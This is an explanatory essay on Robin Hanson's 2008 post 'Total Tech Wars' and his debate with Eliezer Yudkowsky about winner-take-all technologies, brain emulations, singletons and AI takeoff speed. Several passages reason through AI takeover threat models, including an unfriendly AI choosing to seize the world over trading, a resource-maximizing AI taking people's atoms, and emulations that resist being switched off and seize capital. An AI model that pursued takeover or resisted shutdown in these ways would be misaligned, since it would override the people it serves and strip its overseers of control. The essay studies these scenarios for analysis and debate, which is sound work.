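# Robin Hanson's "Total Tech Wars": how expecting a winner-take-all technology could bring on war

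## The 2008 debate and the scenario Hanson was answering

In a blog post called "Total Tech Wars", published on 29 November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people can bring on a ruinous conflict over almost any large new technology simply by expecting others to treat it as a winner-take-all fight. The post was part of a long public argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky about artificial intelligence. It opens with quotations from Yudkowsky and a guest writer, Carl Shulman, who Hanson thought were both taking such a conflict for granted. Most of the post makes little sense without the scenarios those two had laid out over the previous week.

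Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Before that he had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worked on "Friendly AI", the problem of building a very capable machine whose goals are good for people. The two were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, which the LessWrong Wiki describes as a group blog on "the systemic mistakes humans make".

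Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and that its impact would be close to unprecedented. They disagreed about whether a single hand-written AI might go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson reasoned from research on economic growth, where useful ideas spread to others and thousands of small improvements matter more than a few big ones. His favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer behind the mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart foresaw where computing was heading earlier than almost anyone, but his team still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to rewrite its own workings has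 no precedent in economic history, so past growth is a poor guide to it.

MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It contains Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts and comments, guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller, and a transcript of a live debate the two held in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The LessWrong Wiki's index to the debate, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, lists a further post by Hanson in 2014 and an exchange in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program.

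### Foom, ems, singletons and lead time

In the debate, "foom" means a very fast rise in the ability of one AI system or project that leaves the rest of the world behind. The idea is that a program good enough to improve its own code also gets better at improving it, so each improvement helps it make the next. Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view gives the standard example, a single computer that goes in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

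A brain emulation, or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Yudkowsky and others call it an "upload", and Hanson called it a "bot" in his early posts. An em thinks like the person scanned. It is economically unusual because its owner can copy it in an instant and, on a fast enough computer, run it faster than any human thinks. Shulman's example was a Google server farm running millions of emulated programmers, all copied from one woman named Alice.

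The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both qualify, and Bostrom stated that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

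Lead time is the time between the first group reaching a capability and the next group reaching it. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead time was about four years.

### "Total Nano Domination"

Hanson first quotes Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008), posted on 27 November, two days before Hanson's own post. Yudkowsky began by asking why no early leader in computing pulled further and further ahead, even though engineers use computers to design better computers. Computing never had a moment like 1945, when only one country had the decisive weapon.

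He attributes this to the supply chain. Somebody who writes better software, as Engelbart did, still buys chips from Intel and power from the electric company. The private improvement makes neither of those better, so it does little to speed up further improvement. In his preceding post, Yudkowsky had calculated that if a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, getting 50% better at creating it speeds the group up by half a percent, which is easily hidden by ordinary variation.

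One reader objected that Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, had given its owners a supreme military advantage. This has some force as a point about the war, but Yudkowsky's claim was about an advantage that compounds, and Britain did not turn its codebreaking machines into lasting dominance in computing or anything else.

Yudkowsky uses the term "self-swallowing" for technologies that make their own supplies. Molecular nanotechnology, as the engineer Eric Drexler imagined it, would be one example. It would build objects atom by atom, and a factory using it could take raw material from its surroundings, make solar cells for its own power, and build more factories. The factory's owner would depend much less on Intel or the electric company, and any improvement would apply to the whole chain of production at once.

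Yudkowsky first tried the idea on nanotechnology alone, and largely talked himself out of it. In his scenario, a hundred groups race to build a self-replicating factory, and one succeeds a week before the others. That lead might be far too short to take control, even though Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had calculated that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days. The leader would still have to design and debug weapons, surveillance or some other means of control. Self-replication also comes in degrees. A factory might make half of its own parts, or 99% of them, and still import one expensive chip. If twenty-five countries progressed together, sharing some results and hiding others, none would necessarily gain a sudden, decisive lead, and all of them would still have their nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was willing to believe in this kind of gradual progress,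 mainly because design stays hard even after manufacturing becomes easy.

Ems remove that limit, because minds do the design work and an em is a mind that runs as fast as its hardware allows. So Yudkowsky added a second race, for reliable emulations, in a world that already has mature nanotechnology and the extremely fast computers that would come with it. He made the race as close as he could, with the winning state one day ahead. The other teams' ems suffer seizures and memory faults and cannot do research, while the winner's are just sane enough to start repairing themselves.

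The ems start at 10,000 times human speed, so one hour gives each em 10,000 hours of thought, or about 417 days. Yudkowsky supposed that in this first hour they find a way to run at 100,000 times human speed. The second hour then gives each em about eleven years of thought, and by its end they are running at a million times human speed. At that speed, the 22 hours left before the rivals reach the winner's starting point give each em roughly 2,500 years of thought. Even if the ems never got faster than they were at the start, the day would give each of them 27 years.

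These figures depend almost entirely on the hardware. If emulations arrive while computers are still slow, Yudkowsky wrote, the first good ones might run at a hundredth of human speed and give no special advantage. A one-day lead would then allow about 14 minutes of thought. A reader raised another problem by asking whether fast uploads would get results from a particle collider any sooner. Thinking faster doesn't speed up physical experiments. This objection matters less for the task Yudkowsky chose, since repairing and speeding up an em is mostly work on software, but it is a serious objection to the idea that clever ems could go on to conquer the planet.

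Yudkowsky considered whether the winning state might publish its methods and let everyone join in. It would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick for running ems ten times faster still. Hanson picked out this passage, presumably because the scenario had until then been about machines and speeds, and the outcome now starts to depend on what each side believes about the others.

Another example in the same post involves a lead of fifty minutes. Yudkowsky began with the news items that announce a battery 50% better than the last one, which is never heard of again because it is too hard or too expensive to make at scale. In a world of instant manufacturing, a head of defence might have five minutes to work out how that battery changes the balance of power. He then supposed that ems run at 10,000 times human speed and that one state discovers how to make its own think 50% faster,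 fifty minutes before anybody else. At the old speed, fifty minutes gives an em about 347 days of thinking time, while the leader's ems get nearly a year and a half. If they use the extra half-year to find two more improvements of the same size, they end up running at about 3.4 times their original speed, and a minor laboratory result has become, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "the key to world domination". He allowed that trade could reduce this effect, because a local 50% improvement does not cascade far when most of the research a group relies on comes from outside.

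After describing the one-day scenario, Yudkowsky wrote, "Now, I don't really believe in any of this." He expected that somebody would use such computers to force an unfriendly AI into existence first, and that the world would end shortly afterwards. He also called the em race a wrong turn that people should stay away from. He used the scenario to illustrate his general claim that a race for a technology becomes less stable as the technology takes over more of its own supply chain, even if the competitors start level. He did not rule out stability, remarking that the Victorians might have thought it impossible with nuclear missiles. Hanson's quotation omits Yudkowsky's statement that he didn't believe the scenario, which makes him sound more like a forecaster than he was. The omission hardly weakens Hanson's complaint, since Yudkowsky did hold the general claim.

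Hanson first replied the same day, with an economic argument. He reposted parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which argued that futurists habitually imagine people, factories and colonies as far more self-sufficient than they turn out to be. He accepted that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but argued that small connected groups do too, and stay well ahead. If that holds for nanotechnology, no group can do the work of a whole supply chain by itself, and the cascade never starts. "Total Tech Wars" followed two days later and criticized the talk of war.

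### Shulman on governments and obedient ems

Shulman had made his remarks a few days earlier, in response to a post of 22 November in which Hanson described the arrival of ems as a commercial race. Hanson expected dozens of firms to try, with the leader perhaps a year ahead at most. Its owners would become fantastically rich but would be unable to take over the world, because know-how leaks. Shulman replied in the comments that he thought any American or Chinese president who understood the matter would nationalize a firm in that position. Cheap ems would push wages below what a human being needs to live on and upset the military balance, and he found it absurd to suppose that a state would leave them in private hands. In a guest post the same day, he added that a government could then give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run millions of copies of its best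 engineers at once.

Hanson had said he could imagine a rich Stalin running an em project, and that everyone should agree to avoid it. Shulman answered that social democrats or libertarians might run one in much the same way, because they would fear that an uncontrolled em economy would bring great inequality and a wasteful scramble for the resources of space. A state that filled its em population with loyal people, he argued, could disarm the world's dictatorships.

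The remark about a singleton comes from a later guest post, where Shulman used it to argue against Hanson's peaceful picture. Hanson expected biological humans to keep their wealth as owners of capital while ems did the work. Shulman pointed out that better-trained copies would keep arriving, and that owners would switch off the old ones once they could no longer pay for the hardware they run on. Millions of copies would have to accept their own deaths. Ems that were not that obedient would probably seize the capital, and anyone who could make them that obedient could also use them to create a global singleton. Hanson's quotation omits the part about ems accepting their own deaths, which makes the sentence read more like a plan.

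The dilemma is a good one to put to Hanson, but it shows only that the means of conquest would exist, not whether a government would choose to use them. Hanson pressed this point in the comments, writing that Shulman was in effect proposing that peace is impossible because everyone will assume that everyone else sees a total war. Shulman denied this. He wanted treaties backed by inspection, so that nobody would have to trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

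Miller had posted his own scenario on 22 November. In it, a firm or a rich individual builds the first em at enormous cost, and once it is obvious that cheap ones will follow, governments spend trillions trying to develop them first. The American and Chinese militaries might then each take huge risks with safety, although both would prefer that everyone slow down. Hanson commented that there need not be a "race" to "win", and that he supposed he would have to write about this soon.

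Hanson's post is mostly about brain emulation. He called it the largest technological disruption he could foresee that was more likely than not to happen, and he had it in mind when he asked what makes one technology different from all the others. Yudkowsky cared more about AI. In the comments on his own post, he had called nanotechnology "the simpler and less worrisome case" and predicted that AI projects would have larger gaps between them and less to trade. Their argument over AI begins in the replies to "Total Tech Wars", where Yudkowsky answered that some technologies are winner-take-all regardless of what anyone expects.

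## Hanson's argument, step by step

The argument of "Total Tech Wars" fits into four short paragraphs near the top of the post. Hanson did not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. Every new technology helps some people more than others, and leaves some people worse off. So people can frame any new technology as a conflict, with opponents in a race or a war.
2. People can frame any conflict as a total war. They need only believe that the other side wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that whatever one side gains the other loses.
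3. A total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes that it exists.
4. So any technology can become the object of a total tech war through belief alone.

A group that believes it is in a total war will refuse to share the technology, tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, and spend everything on growing or fighting. Hanson pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes to grow quietly, or to let other forces wear the enemy down, and to turn the accumulated resources into weapons only at the end.

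The first two steps are easy to grant, because they only concern how people could describe things, and somebody could describe even the market for lawnmowers as a total war. The argument depends mostly on step 3. A total war in Hanson's sense is partly a matter of what a side believes, so a group that believes it is in one will start acting that way, and to that extent the war is real. But everyone else is not necessarily in it too. Suppose a middle-sized country decides that batteries will settle the fate of nations, stops trading with its neighbours and spends a third of its income on battery laboratories. The neighbours might do the same, or they might go on trading with each other and wait for the country to run out of money.

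Later in the post, Hanson claims more cautiously that if you have enough reason to think that powerful others see a total tech war, "you might be forced to treat it that way yourself". This requires both that the others be powerful and that there be good evidence of what they believe, and even then the result is only a possibility. Hanson supports this weaker claim but gives no reason for his stronger one, that one group's belief is always enough. If the stronger claim were true, much of his advice about weighing evidence of other people's intentions would be pointless.

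The weaker claim describes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to fight if it expects a fight. War can therefore start even if nobody wants it, and the worse it is to be caught unprepared, the less suspicion it takes. If the loser of a race merely earns less, a government can reasonably trust a rival it thinks is probably peaceful. If the loser might be conquered, a fairly small doubt may be enough to start a war. So the size of a technology matters even on Hanson's account, because a bigger prize makes peace easier to upset.

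### Why uncertainty helps whoever is behind

Hanson adds that a large change in technology makes it harder to predict who will come out ahead. In a conflict, this uncertainty favors the losing side, so it brings "hope to underdogs, and fear to overdogs".

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a leader is ahead by 1 unit, and chance then changes that lead by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the leader loses only when luck goes against it by more than two standard deviations, so it wins about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the leader loses when luck goes against it by more than half a standard deviation, so it wins about 69% of the time. The underdog's chance of winning has risen from about 2% to 31%, although its ability hasn't changed. If the standard deviation is 10, the leader wins only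 about 54% of the time.

However, the leader's average lead is 1 unit in all three cases. A firm whose profits rise and fall in proportion to its lead therefore has the same expected profit whether the noise is small or large, though it may dislike the risk. The extra uncertainty does harm when the two sides care only about who finishes first, which is already how people think in a war. Hanson's point therefore explains why a big technology makes an existing conflict more tense, but it does less to explain why the conflict starts.

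The calculation also assumes that the new technology favours neither side. If it favours whoever already has the most money or the best laboratories, the average lead grows along with the noise, and the leader may have little to fear.

### The challenge, and the advice on how to talk

Hanson accepted that brain emulation would be a huge change. In 1994 he had written that most of the future fades into fog, but that emulation looked to him "more like a crack of dawn", a sharp transition with sharp consequences. By 2008 he thought the sharpness of the transition would depend on the order in which the necessary technologies arrived. If scanning and cell modelling were good enough long before computers were cheap, emulations would displace human workers gradually, as the price of computing fell. If computers were already cheap and one group suddenly made the last modelling breakthrough, that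 group could become enormously rich.

That group would still have to decide what to do with the money. Hanson agreed that a group that saw itself in a total war might refuse to cooperate and turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. But he thought nothing about emulation made the group see things that way except that somebody could win big, which is true of all big technologies. Anyone who does not believe that every big technology leads to total war therefore has "to say why this one is different".

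This is a fair demand, and it applies directly to the one-day-lead scenario that Hanson quoted from Yudkowsky. Hanson made it stricter in the comments. He argued that people can see anything as winner-take-all just by expecting others to, so that expectation isn't evidence that one technology is more winner-take-all than usual. He added that anyone who thinks a technology is far more winner-take-all than any other in history needs a very good additional argument. Hanson allowed that facts about how the technology develops might provide one, and said he was still waiting to hear it. The post therefore puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky without claiming that he couldn't meet it.

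Hanson also thought that people who discuss such scenarios have some responsibility for them. They should stay open to evidence that powerful groups will treat a technology as a total war, but they shouldn't treat other people's talk of this as strong evidence. They also shouldn't talk in a way that others could reasonably take as strong evidence about the speaker's intentions.

This is sensible, though hard to follow in practice. A government preparing for a total tech war would have good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders may have little more than stray talk to go on. Yudkowsky also objected to the phrase "total tech war" itself. He said he would never have dreamed of using such a combative phrase, which might spark violence even in the near term, and he challenged Hanson to find anything as inflammatory in Yudkowsky's own writings. The objection was fair. Hanson needed a vivid name for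 the way of thinking he was warning against, but a reader who saw the phrase without the argument could easily take it for a forecast. When Yudkowsky asked whether some true statements about AI were now "forbidden to speak", Hanson answered that he was not suggesting anyone forbid anything.

### Are people biased towards seeing races and wars?

Hanson ends the post with a list of biases. He writes of a "vast graveyard" of government projects that wasted money because some region supposedly had to win some technological race. He says that governments are bad at guessing which races they can win, and that they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting somebody else dominate a technology. He names no projects and does not count the ones that succeeded, so his claim about wasted money is unsupported.

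The claim about being first has better support, although the evidence comes from business, not governments. Early studies found that the first firms into a market kept a larger share of it in the long run. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) recounts later work suggesting that this might not carry over to profits, then describes experiments on why people still believe in the advantage. The early samples were also flawed. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs*, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the histories of firms in 1993 and found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and been overlooked by researchers. Many of the firms that other researchers had counted as pioneers had not been first.

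So people probably do overrate being first in ordinary markets, where a latecomer can study the pioneer's product and make a better one. But the fear about ems and AI is that the first group might be able to stop anyone else from catching up, and how often pioneers fail in ordinary markets has little bearing on that.

The last bias comes from "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a post Hanson had published three days earlier. It relied on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or to do with strangers. According to the theory, each kind of distance also brings the others to mind. Hanson reasoned that people thinking about the far future will therefore tend to imagine global events, uniform groups of strangers and struggles over core values, and be too confident about all of it. They end up convinced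 that history is heading, just as their theories predict, for a worldwide struggle against a united and alien enemy. They neglect the possibility of trillions of odd future creatures who mostly get along and care about their day-to-day pleasures.

A large test has since found little support for this theory. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 78 laboratories and 11,775 people. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. Locking a door, for instance, could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. Distance in time, which matters most for Hanson's argument, raised the average number of abstract choices from 9.09 to 9.41 out of 19. That is an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space and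 unlikelihood had effects close to zero. Social distance seemed to have the opposite effect to the one predicted, until the researchers allowed for the abstract descriptions also sounding nicer.

Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants had been inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that some of the manipulations were weak or confusing. They also reported a new study that found an effect of distance in time. Inattention is probably not the explanation, since Calderon and colleagues got the same 0.08 after they dropped everyone who had failed a comprehension check. Distance in time may still have some effect. When they adjusted for how pleasant the descriptions sounded, it raised the odds of an abstract choice by about a quarter for pairs that sounded equally pleasant. But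 a separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. None of this tests Hanson's further step from abstract thinking to imagining a global war, which was his own extrapolation, but it is now hard to give the argument much weight.

Hanson acknowledged that even a well-established bias wouldn't show that a particular forecast is wrong, but said it should still "give us pause". Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Hanson was trying to reverse stupidity. If people are biased towards a picture with nine features, he argued, it follows only that they neglect futures missing at least one of the features, not that the true future has none of them. Hanson replied that people seem to keep adding matching details to a scenario however many it already has.

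If people are biased toward predicting total war, the mere fact that they predict one is weaker evidence that it will happen. Suppose they predict total war for 90% of the technologies that would bring one and for 60% of those that wouldn't. A prediction then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises a 5% chance to about 7%. But Yudkowsky was offering an argument about supply chains and thinking speeds, not asking anyone to trust his gut feeling, so answering him means finding the step that fails.

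### Leaks, standards and shares

Hanson's alternative to total war is how most conflicts in modern societies already take place, within "systems of peace and property" where the winners seldom use their gains to hurt others much. He wanted em firms to seek profits for their shareholders and be willing to depend on each other, because they expected other firms to do the same. This expectation is also partly self-fulfilling.

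He had already asked what keeps winners from getting too far ahead in "Friendliness Factors", a post of 16 November. Imagine several firms making the next generation of a lawnmower or a mobile phone. How much better will the best one be than the second best, or the average? Hanson listed fifteen factors. The gap widens if the firms start with unequal resources, if each win makes the next one easier, if the leader can cheaply grab and defend something valuable, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. It narrows for reasons such as these:

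- **Information leaks.** Competitors find out what the best firm is doing and copy it.
- **Shared standards.** Firms that build their products in similar ways can understand and use what leaks out.
- **Mutual dependence.** When firms buy parts from each other, one firm's success is also its suppliers' success.
- **Different niches.** Firms that serve different customers may all survive.

Hanson thought history was encouraging on this point. The form of life that all living things share seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but the pioneers of farming and industry got much less far ahead. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily than it once did. He advised anyone worried about a single dominant winner to promote whatever narrows the gap between the leader and the rest. He noted the drawback that someone who cares mainly about how good the best product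 is would want more variation.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was how quickly a competitor can use its output in its further work, which he thought was why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Another was how the competitors see the prize, since those who expect gradual payoffs are more likely to share what they know than those who think they are racing for the Holy Grail.

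That last factor fills a gap in "Total Tech Wars". Hanson says that belief in a total war is self-fulfilling, but he mostly has in mind people's willingness to fight. Belief can also change the technology race itself. Laboratories that expect the winner to take everything will stop publishing, stop buying from each other and guard their staff. Fewer ideas will then leak, so the leader will pull further ahead, as they expected.

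Rivals can also buy shares in each other. Hanson illustrated this with the board game Imperial in a post of 5 December, "Friendly Projects vs. Products". Imperial looks like Diplomacy, a strategy game in which each player runs one of the powers of the First World War and tries to win. But in Imperial the players are bankers trying to profit from the war, and whoever has lent a country the most controls it. A player whose country is threatened can either fight or buy control of the country threatening it.

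To see why this calms things down, suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If each firm's owners also hold 40% of the other firm, the winning side receives 60 and the losing side 40. The difference between winning and losing shrinks from 100 to 20, which reduces the reward for rushing or cutting corners on safety. If each side held half of the other, both would receive 50 and neither would care which firm won.

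The weak point is enforcement. In Imperial, the rules guarantee that a bondholder controls the country, and no player can send in an army to cancel the debt. A project strong enough to ignore the courts could also ignore its shareholders, so the shares are least reliable in the case that worried Yudkowsky. They also do little about a race between governments, because governments don't sell controlling stakes in their military laboratories. Hanson himself expected the main obstacle to be the distrust that hinders all human cooperation.

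Hanson also distinguished the problem of how the winners of a race treat the losers from the problem of whether the new creatures would cooperate with their makers or rebel. Owning shares in a rival firm doesn't help if the firm loses control of what it has built. He said he was unsure which problem people meant when they worried about "friendly AI". Yudkowsky answered that he meant the second, "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

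## Yudkowsky's reply: is winner-take-all a fact about the technology?

Yudkowsky first replied, in the comments on "Total Tech Wars", that Hanson had the default backwards. He thought the technologies under discussion would be winner-take-all unless somebody made a special effort to prevent it. In his view, this could happen without anyone blundering or suspecting anyone else. "We're just there", he wrote, and he wasn't sure there was a way out.

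### Smooth, steep and cliffs

He then described three landscapes a technology might have. In a smooth landscape, nobody can dominate even if the participants share nothing. In a steep one, the outcome depends on sharing. If everyone keeps their discoveries to themselves, one participant's gains compound until it dominates the rest, but if they share, the leader controls too little of the progress to dominate. In a landscape with cliffs, one participant can pull ahead despite sharing. The participants may trade everything they know up to some date, and then one of them makes a further discovery that gives it at least the option of taking over the world. A participant might also deliberately stop sharing its own work while still reading what the others publish.

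Yudkowsky said that only the steep landscape allows self-fulfilling prophecies. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs.

A small game with invented payoffs can test this. Two equal powers each decide whether to trade a new technology or fight over it, without knowing the other's choice.

| Landscape | Trade with a trader | Trade with a fighter | Fight a trader | Fight a fighter |
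|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Steep | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Cliff | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

In the smooth landscape, trading is always better. Even a power that expects its rival to fight should trade, because it gets 5 by trading and 3 by fighting. In the steep landscape, the better choice depends on what the rival does, which makes it an assurance game. If the rival trades with probability *p*, trading is worth 10*p* on average and fighting is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so trading is better only when *p* is above 60%. Two powers that each put the chance at 50% will both fight, and each one's suspicion of the other will prove correct. On the cliff, fighting is always better, even against a rival that is certain to trade.

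So Yudkowsky is right about beliefs about what the other side will do, but beliefs about the technology can still cause a war in the smooth landscape. If both powers mistake that landscape for the steep one and expect a fight, they will fight and get 3 each when they could have had 10. Hanson's complaint that governments overestimate the advantage of being first is about this kind of mistake.

Even in the cliff, both rivals would gain from an enforceable agreement to trade, because two traders get 10 each and two fighters get only 3. A penalty of more than 3 for fighting would make trading the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty between 2 and 3 would turn the cliff back into an assurance game, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Yudkowsky mentioned such agreements, backed by continuous monitoring or by inspection of an AI's source code,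 but they have to be in place before the decisive discovery, because nobody could impose the penalty afterwards.

In the game, the power that gets to the top of the cliff has a reason to fight. This leaves out the possibility of a benevolent winner, which mattered a good deal to Yudkowsky. Such a winner might be able to take over but choose not to, or might do so in a way that the others would welcome.

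### The option to rule

Hanson was not impressed by the distinction between winner-take-all and war. He answered that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or lets you starve. Yudkowsky replied the next day in a post, *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), where he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends, other things being equal, to leave some local actor with the option of becoming a singleton. This is a claim about how the technology develops, and it leaves open whether the actor takes the option or what it does afterwards. One of his examples of a singleton was a "galactic operating system" that an 80% majority of the population could control.

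Whether a decisive lead ends in a takeover depends on who has it. In the comments on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that has just gained such a lead. It could share its technology and trade, for a payoff of 10, or take over the universe, for a payoff of 1,000. He expected it to choose 1,000, and asked whether Hanson agreed. Hanson said that if "unfriendly" means an AI that sees itself in a total war, then of course it would fight, but that Yudkowsky hadn't defined the word.

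*Singletons Rule OK* gives a better answer to that than the comment did. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, or to sort pebbles into heaps, isn't hostile to anyone and needn't think it is in a war. It would still take all the resources it could, including the atoms in people's bodies, unless it had already bound itself by treaty. This seems right as long as the AI wants as much as possible of something and is sure to succeed. The figures 10 and 1,000 depend on both assumptions.

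Yudkowsky also explained why he didn't share Hanson's dislike of singletons. He found a future without one "obviously abhorrent". He argued that when many actors can attack each other, they spend much of what they have on defence and deterrence, and that colonists will race to burn through the resources of space before others get there if nobody can enforce property rights. The second argument came from Hanson's own 1998 paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Yudkowsky added that any future that manages to ban slavery must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computers.

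Hanson conceded that it wasn't obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose which sort to have, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require. He also complained that Yudkowsky's new definition, which made winner-take-all a yes-or-no property, made it harder to compare AI with familiar technologies. He had wanted to place winner-take-all technologies on a continuum, for instance by how much a transition increases the variance in who comes out ahead.

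Miller suggested in the comments that Hanson was claiming no group would dominate after ems arrive, while Yudkowsky was talking about what happens after an intelligence explosion. If many years separate the two events, both could be right. That would settle a good part of the disagreement over "Total Tech Wars", which is mostly about ems, but not the one about AI.

### A line of retreat

Yudkowsky suspected that something besides the evidence was driving the disagreement. He asked whether Hanson had a "line of retreat", his term for working out in advance what you would do if an unwelcome belief turned out to be true. Someone who can't imagine a tolerable life if a belief is true will find it hard to weigh the evidence for it fairly. Yudkowsky's own line of retreat was that if minds couldn't improve themselves fast enough for one to take over, he would try to get uploads to set up a constitution,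 with majority control, that stopped their descendants from wasting the resources of space.

Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win, or failing that, to help the people who most shared his values win.

Yudkowsky thought this was no retreat. He compared it to a religious believer saying that if there is no God, he will just try to ignore the void in his heart. He expected that if Hanson came to believe in large local jumps in ability, he would start by asking how to avoid a total war in that case. Even a proposal to slow AI down by regulation and work on enhancing human beings would count as an answer, he said, although he wasn't recommending it. The criticism is fair, because Hanson had just written a post on how to avoid total wars, and it's odd that he had no advice for the case in which one seemed most likely.

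In a fuller answer, Hanson then conceded that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he "might well join" Yudkowsky's coalition. But a project that tells the world it is building an AI that will take over sounded to him like a declaration of total war on everybody else. He granted that the project might recruit as many allies as it could, that the AI might not favour its makers, and that the makers might feel that rival projects had forced them to act.

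Yudkowsky replied that his views did not fit Hanson's own definition of total war. He did not think the world was committed to total victory over him, or that every dealing with it was zero-sum, since he cooperated with it every time he shopped at a supermarket. He joked that a total war should at least involve stabbing someone in the throat at some point. He also favoured both internal dissent and luxury.

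Hanson said he wasn't much interested in which English words fit best. A person who steps on an ant may hardly be trying, but to an ant that understood what was happening, it might look like total war. Hanson was concerned with the person who shows that he means to step on the ant and has badly underestimated how it can retaliate. If AIs can't in fact take over the world easily, projects that announce plans for such a takeover could start a serious and needless conflict.

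Yudkowsky is right about the definition, since Hanson had defined total war by what a side believes and Yudkowsky plainly didn't believe those things. But Hanson's practical point still holds, because other people will react to what they think a project intends. A government that hears the words "take over the world" is unlikely to ask what the programmer actually believes.

They went over this again on 11 December, after Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He wanted an AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection and to act on whatever had the most coherent support, rather than on its programmers' own values. He thought it unfair to describe this as war on humanity. Hanson called such a plan a kind of "love", perhaps a superior one, but still Yudkowsky's. He said many people would not be grateful for it and would see the attempt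 as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered in the comments on that post that "love" suggests valuing particular things directly, while his proposal was an attempt to be fair. He added that by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy.

Yudkowsky's last substantial reply came four days later in *Not Taking Over the World* (2008). He argued that someone with unlimited power would find it difficult not to take over the world, because doing nothing is also a choice and leaves people sick and poor. He also argued that such power would remove the usual excuses for tyranny, since its holder would not need to crush enemies or watch subjects for signs of rebellion. He asked what Hanson would do with it.

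Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. If they couldn't make a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he said, he would grab it himself, provided he expected to use it better. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and take advice. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it.

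Hanson then said that he approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans, and that his only objection was that too many people might overestimate the chance of needing them and neglect other problems. Yudkowsky took this as "you don't disapprove" and asked what Hanson would advise if the economist Tyler Cowen got the ring. Hanson advised no sudden moves. His objection to the planning is much milder than the one in "Total Tech Wars", which warned that careless talk about such scenarios might itself start a war. Still, the people around the pedestal who might kill whoever reaches for the ring are in much the same position as Hanson's ant.

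### Speed, lead time and reaction time

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. In *Stuck In Throat* (2008), published on the same day as *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's position and accepted that if an AI can suddenly take over the world, and nobody can prevent all the other attempts, the only reasonable strategy is to be first with an AI whose goals you really know. He had trouble with the premises, especially the speed. An AI whose ability doubled in an hour would be growing far faster than past trends suggest or most AI researchers he had talked to expected. The doubling time mattered, he wrote, because it is so much shorter than teams' lead times and the time others need to react.

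The length of the lead relative to the doubling time matters more than speed alone. Suppose two teams grow at the same steady rate and one starts earlier. If ability doubles every hour, a one-day lead makes the leader about 17 million times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, a one-day lead makes the leader only about 2% more capable, but a one-year lead makes it 4,096 times as capable. If ability doubles every year, a one-year lead makes the leader twice as capable. A slower takeoff can therefore still produce a dominant winner, provided the winner is far enough ahead and its advances don't leak to rivals.

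Hanson later estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed about sixty doublings in roughly a week. Yudkowsky thought this much too high. He expected that an AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, and would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold, or about 7 to 20 doublings, before it had nanotechnology. He also said that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. At a steady rate of doubling over those two years, a team one year ahead would be between 10 and 1,000 times as capable as the next.

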